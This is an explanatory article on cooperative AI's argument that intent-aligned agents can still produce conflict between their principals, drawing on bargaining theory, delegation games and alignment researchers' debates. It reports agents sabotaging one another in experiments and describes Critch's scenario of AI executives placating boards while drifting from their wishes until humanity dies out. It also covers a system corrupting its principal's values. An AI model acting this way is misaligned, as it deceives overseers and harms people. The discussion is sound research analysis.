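# Cooperative AI's objection that intent alignment leaves conflict between principals unsolved

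## What the objection says

Cooperative AI is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how people and machines can find ways to improve their joint welfare. Alignment research instead aims to make an AI system pursue what the people it works for want. Researchers in cooperative AI object that success at alignment would leave a large problem unsolved. Even if every AI system faithfully served its owner, the owners would still want different things, and their systems could still fight, bargain badly or ruin a resource they all depend on.

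The framework comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which eight researchers from Oxford, DeepMind and the University of Waterloo wrote for a workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. It led to the creation of a $15 million foundation to support the work, according to the *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* page of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Dafoe worked.

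### Principals, agents and intent alignment

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "principal" to mean the person, group or other entity on whose behalf an agent acts. They tend to reserve "agent" for AI systems that are fairly autonomous, self-sufficient and goal-directed, but they acknowledge that the line between agents and other systems is not always clear.

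Intent alignment is a relation between an AI system and its principal. The system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published this definition in April 2018 and restated it on the podcast AXRP in 2021. Because the definition depends on what the system is trying to do, an assistant that books the wrong hotel after misjudging its principal's taste is still aligned. It would be misaligned if it knew which hotel its principal wanted and booked another for reasons of its own. Christiano's usual example of misalignment is a system that wants a great many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

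The definition of intent alignment puts no condition on what the principal wants, which need not be fair, wise, or compatible with what other people want. In the interview, Christiano uses what "you" want and what "we" want interchangeably. This makes no difference when there is only one principal, but when two principals disagree, there may be no "we" for a system to be aligned with.

*MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents that belong to different owners, defines a session as having several principals if at least two independent principals each have an agent in it and no principal has authority over the others' agents. Two agents of one principal can take a disagreement to that principal, who decides, but nobody has the authority to settle a disagreement between Alice's agent and Bob's agent. These two agents also cannot safely trust each other's reports, because Alice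 and Bob may have different goals and one of them may gain from a false report.

### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Dafoe and colleagues describe the same difference as one between vertical and horizontal coordination problems. A vertical problem has a clear principal, whose preferences take priority over the machine's, such as getting an email assistant to answer letters as its user would like. A horizontal problem has several principals, whose preferences should all count. They say alignment research works on vertical problems, and they call horizontal ones "the heart of Cooperative AI". They expect the two kinds of problem to often occur together, with one person and their AI system on one side and another person and theirs on the other. As the systems improve, more of the cooperation, or failure to cooperate, will take place directly between the machines, as when self-driving cars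 coordinate on the road.

How hard a horizontal problem is depends on how far the parties' interests agree. Cases range from pure common interest, where any gain for one party is also a gain for the others, to pure conflict, where a gain for one always means a loss for another. Everything in between is a mixed-motive situation, in which the parties can gain by cooperating but some of their interests conflict.

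A wide range of games lies between pure conflict and pure common interest. In the simplest kind, two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes. There are 144 distinct games of this kind, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. With a third player, pure conflict almost disappears, since two of the three can usually gain by combining against the other. These counts don't measure how often each kind of game occurs in the world. Dafoe and colleagues say only that they believe pure conflict is relatively rare there too, which seems right for trade, traffic and most politics.

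When alignment succeeds, one human and one machine have a pure common interest, which puts them at one end of this range. The authors call this "an edge case in the space of cooperation problems", though alignment may still be extremely difficult to achieve. Its success doesn't change the relationship between the two humans from what it was before either of them had a machine.

Cooperative AI, as the authors define it, "takes the fundamental preferences of agents as given" and studies how parties with those preferences could all end up better off. It therefore doesn't aim to make principals kinder, or to build agents that overrule them on moral grounds. Aligning a machine's preferences with a human's falls largely outside the field, as does most work on controlling machines whose alignment has failed.

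The authors infer from this division of labour that alignment research concentrates on alignment and control and "relatively" underprioritises bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment. They base this claim on the structure of the vertical problem and do not measure it. In a rough citation count, they found that around 10 to 15% of citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to studies of pure conflict, such as chess and poker, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. This supports the complaint that machine learning had spent too much of its effort on games in which nobody can cooperate, but it is not evidence about what alignment researchers were doing.

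### The four capabilities

The authors want four things built instead. *Understanding* is the ability to predict the consequences of actions and the beliefs, preferences and behaviour of others. For example, a researcher who does not know which project a willing collaborator prefers may start on the wrong one, and both lose. *Communication* is the ability to share information and intentions, which requires a common language and, where interests conflict, some way of being believed. *Commitment* is the ability to make promises or threats that others can rely on, for instance by signing a contract or putting a reputation at stake. *Institutions* are the conventions, norms and formal rules that shape what the parties can do and expect of one another, such as a convention about which side of the road to drive on, or a constitution.

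None of these changes the parties' preferences. They are also dangerous in the wrong hands, as Dafoe and colleagues discuss at length. An agent that can make a credible promise can also make a credible threat, and firms that cooperate smoothly may be running a cartel. In reply, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to improve overall welfare. Part of their reasoning is that when both sides get better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train end up evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They think this argument holds best for coercion that only moves wealth from one party to another and destroys nothing, and it has little force where only one side gains the skill.

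### Three claims in one objection

People who say that "alignment is not enough" may be making any of three claims, each stronger than the last and each needing its own argument. The *insufficiency claim* is the logical point that aligning every agent with its principal does not guarantee peace between the principals. The *technical-work claim* is that the remaining problem calls for research on AI systems themselves, and that law, diplomacy and markets will not solve it alone. The *priority claim* is that this research should take priority over work on alignment.

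The bluntest version of the insufficiency claim comes from Hammond and colleagues. Aligning AI agents with different actors, they write, is "insufficient to prevent conflict if those actors have diverging interests". They cite Dafoe and colleagues for this along with four other works. The wording of the 2020 paper is milder, but the claim follows from it directly, and one of its own examples is enough to prove the point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two parties each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and the payoffs (A's first, then B's) are these:

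| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Suppose two principals, A and B, each care only about their own payoff, and each sends a perfectly aligned agent to play once. If B's agent cooperates, A gets 1.5 if A's agent defects and 1 if it cooperates. If B's agent defects, A gets 0 if A's agent defects and −0.5 if it cooperates. Defecting is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B. Both agents therefore defect, and each principal gets 0, although each would have got 1 if both agents had cooperated.

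Both agents are aligned with their principals, and better information would not have helped, since both sides already know everything about the game. A conditional commitment would help. If A's agent could bind itself to cooperate if and only if B's agent does, B's agent would do best to cooperate as well. Intent alignment makes an agent want to serve its principal, but it does not enable the agent to make a binding commitment.

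Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that some party could do better without any other doing worse. Wars, lawsuits and overfishing all count. This broad definition makes it easy to show that intent alignment doesn't guarantee the absence of conflict, because a single missed bargain is a counterexample. It also makes the claim less alarming than it may sound. They expect well-aligned agents to show a mixture of cooperation and competition "mirroring human society", and human society reaches many bargains despite its wars.

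Recent papers still argue that intent alignment is insufficient. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) concluded that "coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level" after experiments in which agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged one another's work. Großmann (2026) makes a more general argument in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He argues that guaranteeing each system is aligned does not guarantee that the group is, and that a guarantee about the group may not hold once the group meets people, institutions and changing incentives. He concedes that none of the experiments he cites on groups of agents establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. For now, the logical argument is therefore stronger than the experimental one.

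Großmann's paper also illustrates why the claim about technical work needs a further premise. He accepts that alignment is insufficient, but gives most emphasis to political, institutional and societal measures, along with monitoring AI's effects after deployment. Someone can believe that agents will carry on their principals' conflicts and still think that courts and treaties should deal with them.

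Dafoe and colleagues' main claim is the one about technical work, but they present that work as an opportunity. They call Cooperative AI a "bet" that certain conversations between fields will be productive, and they say AI has "much to contribute" to a problem that economics, law and political science also address. They also argue for starting early, because cooperation depends on established vocabularies, norms and protocols, and a society that deploys AI systems carelessly could lock itself into poor ones.

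A comment in *Nature* the following year, by Dafoe, Larson, Graepel and three others, went further. According to an account from Larson's department at Waterloo, the Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they doubt that other AI research will produce cooperative intelligence as a side effect, and they call for a science devoted to it. The case that such a field is needed, and not just an opportunity, depends on this prediction, because the gap might close without a special field if general progress also produced good negotiators. Evidence about how AI develops can count against the prediction.

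Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, summarised the comment in his Alignment Newsletter. He divided its subject into cooperation between AI systems, cooperation between AI systems and people, and cooperation between people with AI's help, for example through machine translation. Shah agreed that progress on all three would make the world better in expectation. He thought a system good at dealing with any other agent should be less likely to end up in conflict or failed bargaining. He was less sure about the method favoured in the comment, multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn by trial and error while interacting with each other. He could imagine that fine-tuning a large language model to be cooperative, using human judgments, would work better.

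The 2020 paper lists safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness as directions that many researchers already emphasise, and recommends adding cooperation to the list. It calls safety and alignment "the complement to Cooperative AI" for achieving broad coordination in society, and in that comparison it doesn't rank either above the other. Shah's summary says the paper recommends cooperative AI "rather than" autonomous AI built for settings with no one else in them, so the contrast there is not with alignment.

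Unlike Dafoe and colleagues, the Effective Altruism Forum post *intent alignment should not be the goal for agi x risk* ranks aligning AI with society as a whole above intent alignment. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and "x-risk" is the risk of an existential catastrophe.) The post argues that work on intent alignment at best draws resources away from aligning AI with society, and at worst makes that harder, if intent-aligned AGI arrives first. It proposes building into AI systems the kind of authoritative means for resolving conflict that human societies already have. This is much more ambitious than anything Dafoe and colleagues ask for, and a good argument for working on alignment first would count against this proposal without weakening their case.

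## How faithful agents can still end in conflict

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a harsh test of faithful agents because they move once and cannot bargain. Most real disputes allow negotiation. If a fight would cause losses on both sides, some settlement should leave each better off than fighting, and two competent agents ought to find it. To explain conflict between aligned agents, one therefore has to identify what stops them from settling.

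Political scientists have long asked the same question about states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that only two explanations for war between rational states are convincing. Either the states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or they cannot credibly promise to keep to a deal. He set aside leaders who start wars because they enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Such a leader is an agent who fails their principal, so Fearon's theory covers the wars that would remain if every leader served their state faithfully.

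In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a 2022 sequence of posts, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni applied this analysis to AGI. They added miscoordination, in which both sides want a deal but commit to incompatible ones. Agents can also fail to reach a deal because they disagree about which one is fair, even when neither is trying to take advantage of the other.

### The bargaining range

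Suppose two agents, A and B, dispute a prize of 100, which they can divide however they like. If they fight, each side loses 10 and the winner takes the whole prize. Each agent is perfectly aligned with its principal, who cares only about their own average payoff. If A would win with probability 0.8, fighting is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 to A and 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to B. Any division that gives A between 70 and 90 is at least as good for both as a fight.

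Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and the two *c*'s are the sides' costs as shares of the prize. Its width is the sum of the costs, so a range exists whenever fighting has any cost. The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the prize finely enough.

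### Private information

Now suppose only A's side knows how strong A is. If A is strong, it wins with probability 0.8, so a fight is worth 70 to it. If A is weak, it wins with probability 0.3, so a fight is worth 20. B's agent thinks there is a 0.3 chance that A is strong. It can make one final offer, which A's agent accepts if the offer is at least as good for A as fighting.

| B's offer to A | B gets if A is weak | B gets if A is strong | B's average | Chance of a fight |
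|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 20 | 80 | 10 (after a fight) | 59 | 30% |
| 70 if A proves its strength, otherwise 20 | 80 | 30 | 65 | 0 |

Without proof, B's faithful agent offers 20, and the two sides fight 30% of the time. An offer between 20 and 70 would be a waste, since a weak A accepts 20 anyway and a strong A still refuses. B's agent would switch to the safe offer of 70 only if it put the chance that A is strong above 5 in 7, or about 71%. Making the agent more loyal to B wouldn't change this, because offering 20 serves B best despite the risk of a fight.

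B's agent can't find out whether A is strong just by asking. If it offered more to anyone who claimed to be strong, a weak A's faithful agent would make the same claim and collect 70 instead of 20, so B's agent should ignore the answer. Fearon proves more generally that announcements don't change the risk of war if making them requires no sacrifice. He finds the same pattern in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. A signal that does require sacrifice, such as mobilising troops, is more informative, because a state that doesn't mean to fight is less willing to send it. But such signals can themselves raise the risk of war.

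Unlike talk, proof of A's strength would prevent a fight. B would average 65, a gain of 6, and A would lose nothing. The gain is the 20 that a fight destroys multiplied by the 30% chance of a fight, and B gets all of it because B makes the offer. If providing proof left A even slightly worse off, A's faithful agent would have no reason to do it unless B's side compensated A.

Proving a claim can also reveal too much. States rarely publish their war plans, because an enemy who knows them will fight better. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan based its estimate on good intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knowledge of its own reformed army. Fearon notes that most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia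 had, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's announcements about the quality of its forces.

Software agents might have a way around this. The second post in the sequence, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, describes agents that make copies of themselves, which inspect one another and report back only what the bargain requires. An agent might also disclose a secret only if the other side has committed not to exploit it. According to the post, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, shows that agents able to make such conditional disclosures and commitments always have an efficient equilibrium available, meaning a stable outcome that wastes nothing. How soon AI systems will have these abilities is a separate dispute.

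### Promises that nobody can enforce

Now suppose there is no secret, and both sides know that A would win a fight this year with probability 0.8. They also know that B is growing stronger, so A's chance next year will be only 0.3. A fight now would settle ownership for good, but either side could reopen a peaceful division next year. Suppose also that only the final division matters.

A's agent can get 70 by fighting now. If it waits until next year, fighting will be worth 60 to B, so B's agent will not concede more than 40. B would gladly promise A 70, because that would leave B with 30, while a war now would leave it with 10. But next year, B's faithful agent would serve B best by breaking the promise. A's agent expects this, so it attacks now. B would have been better off with an agent that visibly could not break its promise.

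Fearon argues that this inability to commit causes preventive wars, and that the shift in power alone would not. If promises were enforceable, the rising side could compensate the declining one in advance. A state that expects to lose a race to build superintelligence is in A's position. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's point to such races, and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state succeeds.

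Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, are hard to divide. Fearon thought this a weaker explanation of war, since side payments or a lottery can often replace division. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes a version of the lottery from the political scientist Robert Powell. The two sides run a war simulator that they both trust, and the simulated winner gets everything. If A has a 0.8 chance of winning, the lottery is worth 80 to A and 20 to B, which is 10 more for each than a real fight. But if A loses the lottery, it can still start a real fight, which is worth 70 to it. The lottery therefore prevents war only if both sides have bound themselves to accept the result, so the indivisible prize becomes a commitment problem.

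### Incompatible commitments

Binding commitments would prevent that war, but they can also start one. In the earlier example of the strong A, the bargaining range runs from 70 to 90. A's agent could bind itself to accept no less than 85. If B's agent learned of this in time, it would take the remaining 15, which is more than the 10 it would get from a fight. B's agent could instead bind itself to accept no less than 25, and A's agent would then settle for 75. But if each agent binds itself before it learns what the other has done, their demands total 110 and they fight over a prize of 100, even though neither hid its strength and both kept their word.

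Clifton compares this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. In his version, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, while both lose 10 if they crash. With these payoffs, driving on is the better choice for anyone more than 90% sure the other will swerve. If both drivers are that sure, they will crash, even though each chose rationally given their beliefs. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so both have a reason to do it first. Clifton worries about a similar "commitment race" between AI systems or the people who run them.

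Greater transparency may make conflict less likely or more likely. An agent that can watch its rival closely is less likely to commit itself without knowing what the rival has done. But a threat works only if the other side can see it, so transparency also makes threats more worthwhile. Clifton and colleagues suggest layered commitments, in which two agents whose first demands clash fall back on a further round of bargaining. They think this could reduce the danger, though agents will still sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

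### Disagreement over which deal is fair

So far A and B have each wanted as much as possible. Suppose instead that both principals want a fair deal and build their agents accordingly. They may still have different ideas of fairness, and Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, show how this can leave both with nothing. Their simplest example is a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players gain only if they choose the same composer (A's payoff comes first):

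| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Meeting at Bach gives the larger total payoff, 5 against 4. Meeting at Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin that both can see gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the two payoffs, a standard the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining. All three principles are impartial, in that they would give the same result if the players swapped names. But if A's designers train for the largest total and B's designers train for the worse-off player, A's agent goes to Bach, B's goes to Stravinsky, and both get zero. In a symmetric version, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 2, 3, every impartial principle leads to the coin toss, so this disagreement wouldn't arise.

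Stastny and colleagues tested this by separately training agents with learning algorithms built to encourage cooperation, then having them play each other in four small games. In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a grid game about collecting coins, the agents typically cooperated. In the two lopsided bargaining games, performance dropped a little between agents trained on the same standard of fairness and sharply between agents trained on different ones. One algorithm used a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent cooperates until it detects cheating and then punishes. In the lopsided coin game, some of these agents mistook an opponent's attempt at a different fair outcome for cheating and retaliated.

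The researchers then gave the tit-for-tat agents a set of acceptable standards. An agent that found its opponent following a different standard would switch to another from its own set before considering punishment. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had nothing in common. But an agent willing to accept either the largest total or a more equal split will end up with the more equal split whenever its opponent accepts nothing else. A faithful agent whose principal prefers one standard therefore has some reason to insist on it, and two agents that insist on different standards have again made incompatible commitments.

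The games were small, and the researchers wrote the list of standards and the rule for switching by hand. They also assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards. Real principals have reasons to hide what they want, so the experiments probably make the problem look easier than it is. Agents that could discuss principles of fairness with each other might do better, and the paper proposes training such agents.

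### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, ask how much principals can lose when their agents interact. In a delegation game each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Principals and agents may value the outcomes differently. The paper measures the principals' loss as the gap between the best average welfare possible for them and the average they get.

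In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car, and a seafront road, worth 2. If both choose the same route, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the seafront. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If one had taken the seafront, the average would have been (6 + 2) / 2 = 4. If the passengers value the routes exactly as the cars do, both cars are perfectly aligned, but the passengers still get an average of 1 less than if the cars had taken different routes.

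The paper's main theorem puts an upper limit on this loss. For agents that make no mistakes of their own, it reads:

loss ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *m̂*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *IA*<sub>i</sub>) + *r*\*(1 − *CC*)(*w*<sub>best</sub> − *w*<sub>worst</sub>) + *R*

The first term accounts for misalignment. *IA*<sub>i</sub> measures how similar agent *i*'s preferences are to its principal's, from 0 for exact opposites to 1 for identical preferences. *m̂*<sub>i</sub> is the strength of the principal's preferences, *n* is the number of principals, and *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures the distance between preferences.

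The middle term accounts for failure to cooperate. *w*<sub>best</sub> is the highest average welfare the agents could reach by their own measure, and *w*<sub>worst</sub> is what they get in their worst equilibrium, a situation in which no agent can gain by changing its action alone. *CC* (collective capability) is the share of the gap between the two that the agents close. *r*\* converts the agents' units into the principals'. For the two cars, *CC* is 0 and the gap is 4 − 3 = 1, so the limit is 1, which equals the passengers' loss.

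*R* accounts for miscalibration, in which the agents give one principal's interests too much weight relative to another's. Suppose one joint plan is worth 10 to Alice and nothing to Bob, and another is worth 4 to Bob and nothing to Alice. Alice's agent ranks outcomes as she does, but records her gains at a third of their size. It is still perfectly aligned, because rescaling her gains doesn't change the ranking. Yet agents that cooperate perfectly to maximise their own total will pick Bob's plan, since 4 is more than 3.3, and the principals will get a total of 4 instead of 10. *R* is zero if all the agents scale their principals' gains by the same factor, or if they all have the same preferences.

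If all three terms are zero, the principals lose nothing, but a small value for any one term does not guarantee a good outcome. The paper proves that even when every agent is perfectly aligned and individually competent, the principals can lose almost everything at stake in the only equilibrium. In a severe Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each side gets 100 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 101 and its victim gets 0. Both faithful agents defect, so each principal loses 99 out of a range of 101. The paper also constructs games in which the agents have almost identical preferences and the loss is still nearly total.

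If the agents make mistakes, the limit has another term, which can be large because small errors by several agents can compound in a way that one agent's errors would not.

The theorem assumes a fixed set of principals, each with exactly one agent, in a game where everyone chooses a strategy once. It also assumes that adding up different people's welfare makes sense, and it leaves out harm to outsiders. It gives only an upper bound on the principals' losses, so a large term in the bound doesn't show that they will actually lose much. Because the paper measures collective capability by how well the agents end up doing, we can't use the theorem to learn what would make them cooperate better.

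In simulations of random games with about ten outcomes each, the principals did better as alignment or capability rose. Alignment mattered more, which the researchers attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. The theorem supports the claim that alignment is insufficient, but neither the theorem nor the simulations favour putting cooperation ahead of alignment.

### Unendorsed conflict

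In the example with the hidden strength, B's principal might stand by the low offer even after losing the gamble, since an average of 59 is better than 30. Clifton and colleagues focus on a narrower class of conflicts between AI systems, which they call unendorsed. These result from decisions that none of the principals would approve after an appropriate process of reflection. The definition depends on what a principal would have approved when the agent was deployed, so an AI system cannot make a conflict count as endorsed by changing its principal's mind later. They admit that the definition is vague. They narrow the question because neither alignment nor any other technical work on AI systems will help much if people knowingly order an unjustified war.

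Many causes of unendorsed conflict would disappear if alignment succeeded. For example, a system that learns to be spiteful from its training data, against its developers' wishes, is misaligned. *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), the last post in the Center on Long-Term Risk's sequence, lays out what would remain in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. For intent-aligned AGIs to end up in unendorsed conflict, two things have to go wrong together. The systems must either lack some cooperative capability or misunderstand what their principals want in matters of conflict, and consulting the principals must fail to prevent the conflict.

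A capability could be missing because the systems settled on a poor design too early. An AGI that is opaque to its rivals might be able to build a more transparent successor, but stopping to do so could put it at a serious disadvantage if the work takes time and its rivals press ahead. Early systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another or redesign themselves. If they lock in a design that leaves them unable to prove their strength or keep their promises, the fights in the examples above count as unendorsed, provided that no principal would have approved of that design.

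An agent can be wrong about how bad its principal would find a particular war, or about how the principal would want to think through a difficult bargain. People in disputes often act on biases they would disown on reflection, such as assuming that any gain for the other side is a loss for them. A system that learns from their behaviour could treat such a bias as a real preference.

An aligned system should normally check with its principal before doing anything irreversible, and this is the best reason to expect that such faults won't lead to war. Clifton and colleagues describe two ways this check could fail. The system may have unintentionally corrupted its principal's values during their earlier deliberations, so that the principal now approves of something they would once have rejected. Or a catastrophe may have left the principals unable to correct the system, which goes on acting on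 a mistaken idea of what they wanted. A conflict that escalated at machine speed would also leave little time for consultation.

They don't assign probabilities to these scenarios, and they expect the real disagreement to be about how likely the scenarios are. Unendorsed conflict requires two faults at once, so it is less likely than either fault alone, but the two may well occur together. A system that is confidently wrong about its principal's wishes has less reason to ask about them, and competition that rushes developers into a poor design also leaves them less time to supervise it.

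## Replies from alignment researchers, and the answers to them

Christiano, whose definition of intent alignment appears above, agrees that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. He and several other alignment researchers doubt that this problem needs much separate research. They argued about it at length in 2021, in the comments on a story about how AI-run companies could kill everyone.

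### Hidden misalignment in the disaster stories

The story comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch published in March 2021. Companies adopt software that can manage staff and make business decisions. Those that automate fastest outcompete the rest, until a "production web" of companies can trade and build without input from anyone outside it. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, and the abundant cheap goods make it hard to bring a legal case against them. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need, and humanity dies out.

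Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks and governments that try to keep up. The story ends the same way each time because competitive pressure drives it, whichever company or machine takes each step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon rejoins them, so redirecting the whole group can be easier than keeping one person away. He infers that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system may not stop such a process. But he also thinks that aligning the agents and easing the competition are both valuable, and arguably both necessary.

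Christiano replied that the story would basically be resolved if each AI were well aligned with its own principal. The companies' shareholders presumably want to stay alive, so he asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening, and why it would work harder to secure electricity for factories than oxygen for its owners. The story describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned to produce successful business practices, which sounded to Christiano like a plain statement that the companies were misaligned.

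Critch answered that boards would give up alignment a little at a time. At first, each board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the chief executive's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to carry on without meeting. The chief executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement.

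Part of the dispute was about the word "aligned". Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding "almost aligned" up to "aligned", since 0.9999 is close to 1 but becomes practically zero when multiplied by itself a million times. This illustrates the danger only if small errors compound and nobody corrects them. Christiano was willing to speak of degrees, but said that a system that keeps its board content while drifting ever further from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. On his definition he is right, at least if the system understands where its actions are leading. Critch's revised story still gives a reason why principals who know how to keep their systems aligned might choose not to.

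The strength of that reason depends on what alignment costs. Christiano thinks that looking after human values costs very little, so companies that neglect them would gain ground very slowly. Suppose the average investor saves 99% of their income, while someone who also spends on human welfare saves 95%. He estimated that the second person's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the share would fall by only about 31%.

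Critch replied that small advantages would add up because they are too small to alarm anyone. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. Within one, a subculture puts efficiency first and gradually makes the whole culture more productive. The rival culture, afraid of falling behind, encourages a similar subculture of its own. In time the two subcultures cooperate and overwhelm their host cultures.

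Christiano asked why the subcultures would cooperate. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose money, and competition would drive it out of business. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is possible, but any two parties can make a mutually beneficial deal, so it doesn't explain why the subcultures would bargain better than their countries. The exchange ended without agreement, and this remains the weakest step in Critch's argument.

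### Leaving cooperation to aligned AI

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested in the same discussion that people with an aligned AI could ask it to design cooperative ones. She added that uncooperative AIs would have a reason to rebuild themselves to be cooperative, even if each thought there was only a small chance the others would do the same.

The Prisoner's Dilemma in the first section shows why a small chance might be enough. In that game, each side got 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. Suppose an agent can rebuild itself to cooperate with any agent rebuilt in the same way and defect against all others. It still gets 0 against an ordinary defector, but it gets 1 against a rival that has also rebuilt itself. If rebuilding lowers its payoff by 0.05, it is worth doing when the chance that the rival has done it is above 5%. The calculation depends on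 that reduction being small and on each agent being able to verify how the other works.

Dafoe calls a broader form of this idea the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". Clifton and colleagues report it as the hypothesis that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. One participant in the discussion of Critch's post gave a reason to believe something similar. If an AI plans by predicting what its principal would approve of, its bargaining should improve along with its other abilities, and it should avoid a ruinous contest that no principal would want.

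Clifton and colleagues answer that early competition could lock in poor designs, and that there may be fundamental computational limits on how far agents can prove their commitments or disclose what they know. Even without such limits, these abilities alone wouldn't prevent incompatible commitments or remove spite.

Verification is also a practical difficulty. A reader of their work asked how an agent given a copy of its rival to inspect would know the copy was genuine. The reply was that the case for optimism can indeed be overstated, since the theoretical papers on agents that read one another's code don't really discuss how an agent could be sure it had the right code.

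In the comments on Critch's post, one participant made the argument about early commitments more concrete by describing a war between aligned systems. Political leaders hand over military decisions to AI systems, wrongly believing the systems are competent to make them. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats and persuade the leaders, in good faith, that these are safe. Then something triggers the threats, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop it. Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly delegate so much to systems so bad at the job. He argued that an AI powerful enough to be given that role should be able to forecast the risk and warn them.

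The other participant replied that leaders might see the systems excel at other tasks and assume they were good at this one too. If leaders did judge correctly, that might only be because researchers had already built realistic tests of how AI systems handle conflict. This is a good argument for doing some of the work early, but it applies to much less than the whole field. Clifton and colleagues tentatively consider two directions most promising: keeping aligned AIs from locking in catastrophic bargaining decisions, and finding out where conflict-prone preferences come from. If Kosoy is right about delegation, much of the remaining research on cooperation could wait for help from more capable systems. She presented her argument as plausible, and said these questions definitely needed more research.

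### Coordination as a human problem

Christiano expects coordination among reasonably well-aligned AI systems to be very similar to coordination among people. He therefore thinks it is generally more valuable to help existing people and institutions coordinate, and to study the problems they actually have, than to work on multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational methods for combining preferences. He also doubts that cooperation deserves special status. Like greater intelligence, it helps people solve problems but also makes many future problems arrive sooner, because human activity causes most of them. He guessed that improving cooperation strikes a better balance between these effects than giving people bigger brains, but a worse one than giving people and institutions more accurate beliefs.

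Critch agreed with much of this, but thought Christiano underestimated what technical research could do for human institutions. His example was the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically, so the parties don't have to trust each other to keep it. He claimed only that a technical insight had already changed how some people cooperate, not that blockchains would save the world.

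Critch expected technology companies to pay for alignment research anyway, because they want their products to do as they are told. He thought nobody had the same incentive to solve bargaining between companies, so newcomers would do more good by working on problems with several parties. He wasn't asking Christiano or other alignment researchers to change fields. Christiano pointed out that in Critch's own story, the companies try to make their systems do what they want and fail.

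Critch's argument is hard to reconcile with another of his predictions. He expects companies to deploy a system once it is reliable enough to give them a competitive advantage, but that level of reliability may be much lower than humanity's survival requires. If so, companies will not pay for the rest of the alignment work, and that work is neglected too. Critch also admitted that companies would be less tempted to sacrifice alignment if it were cheaper and easier.

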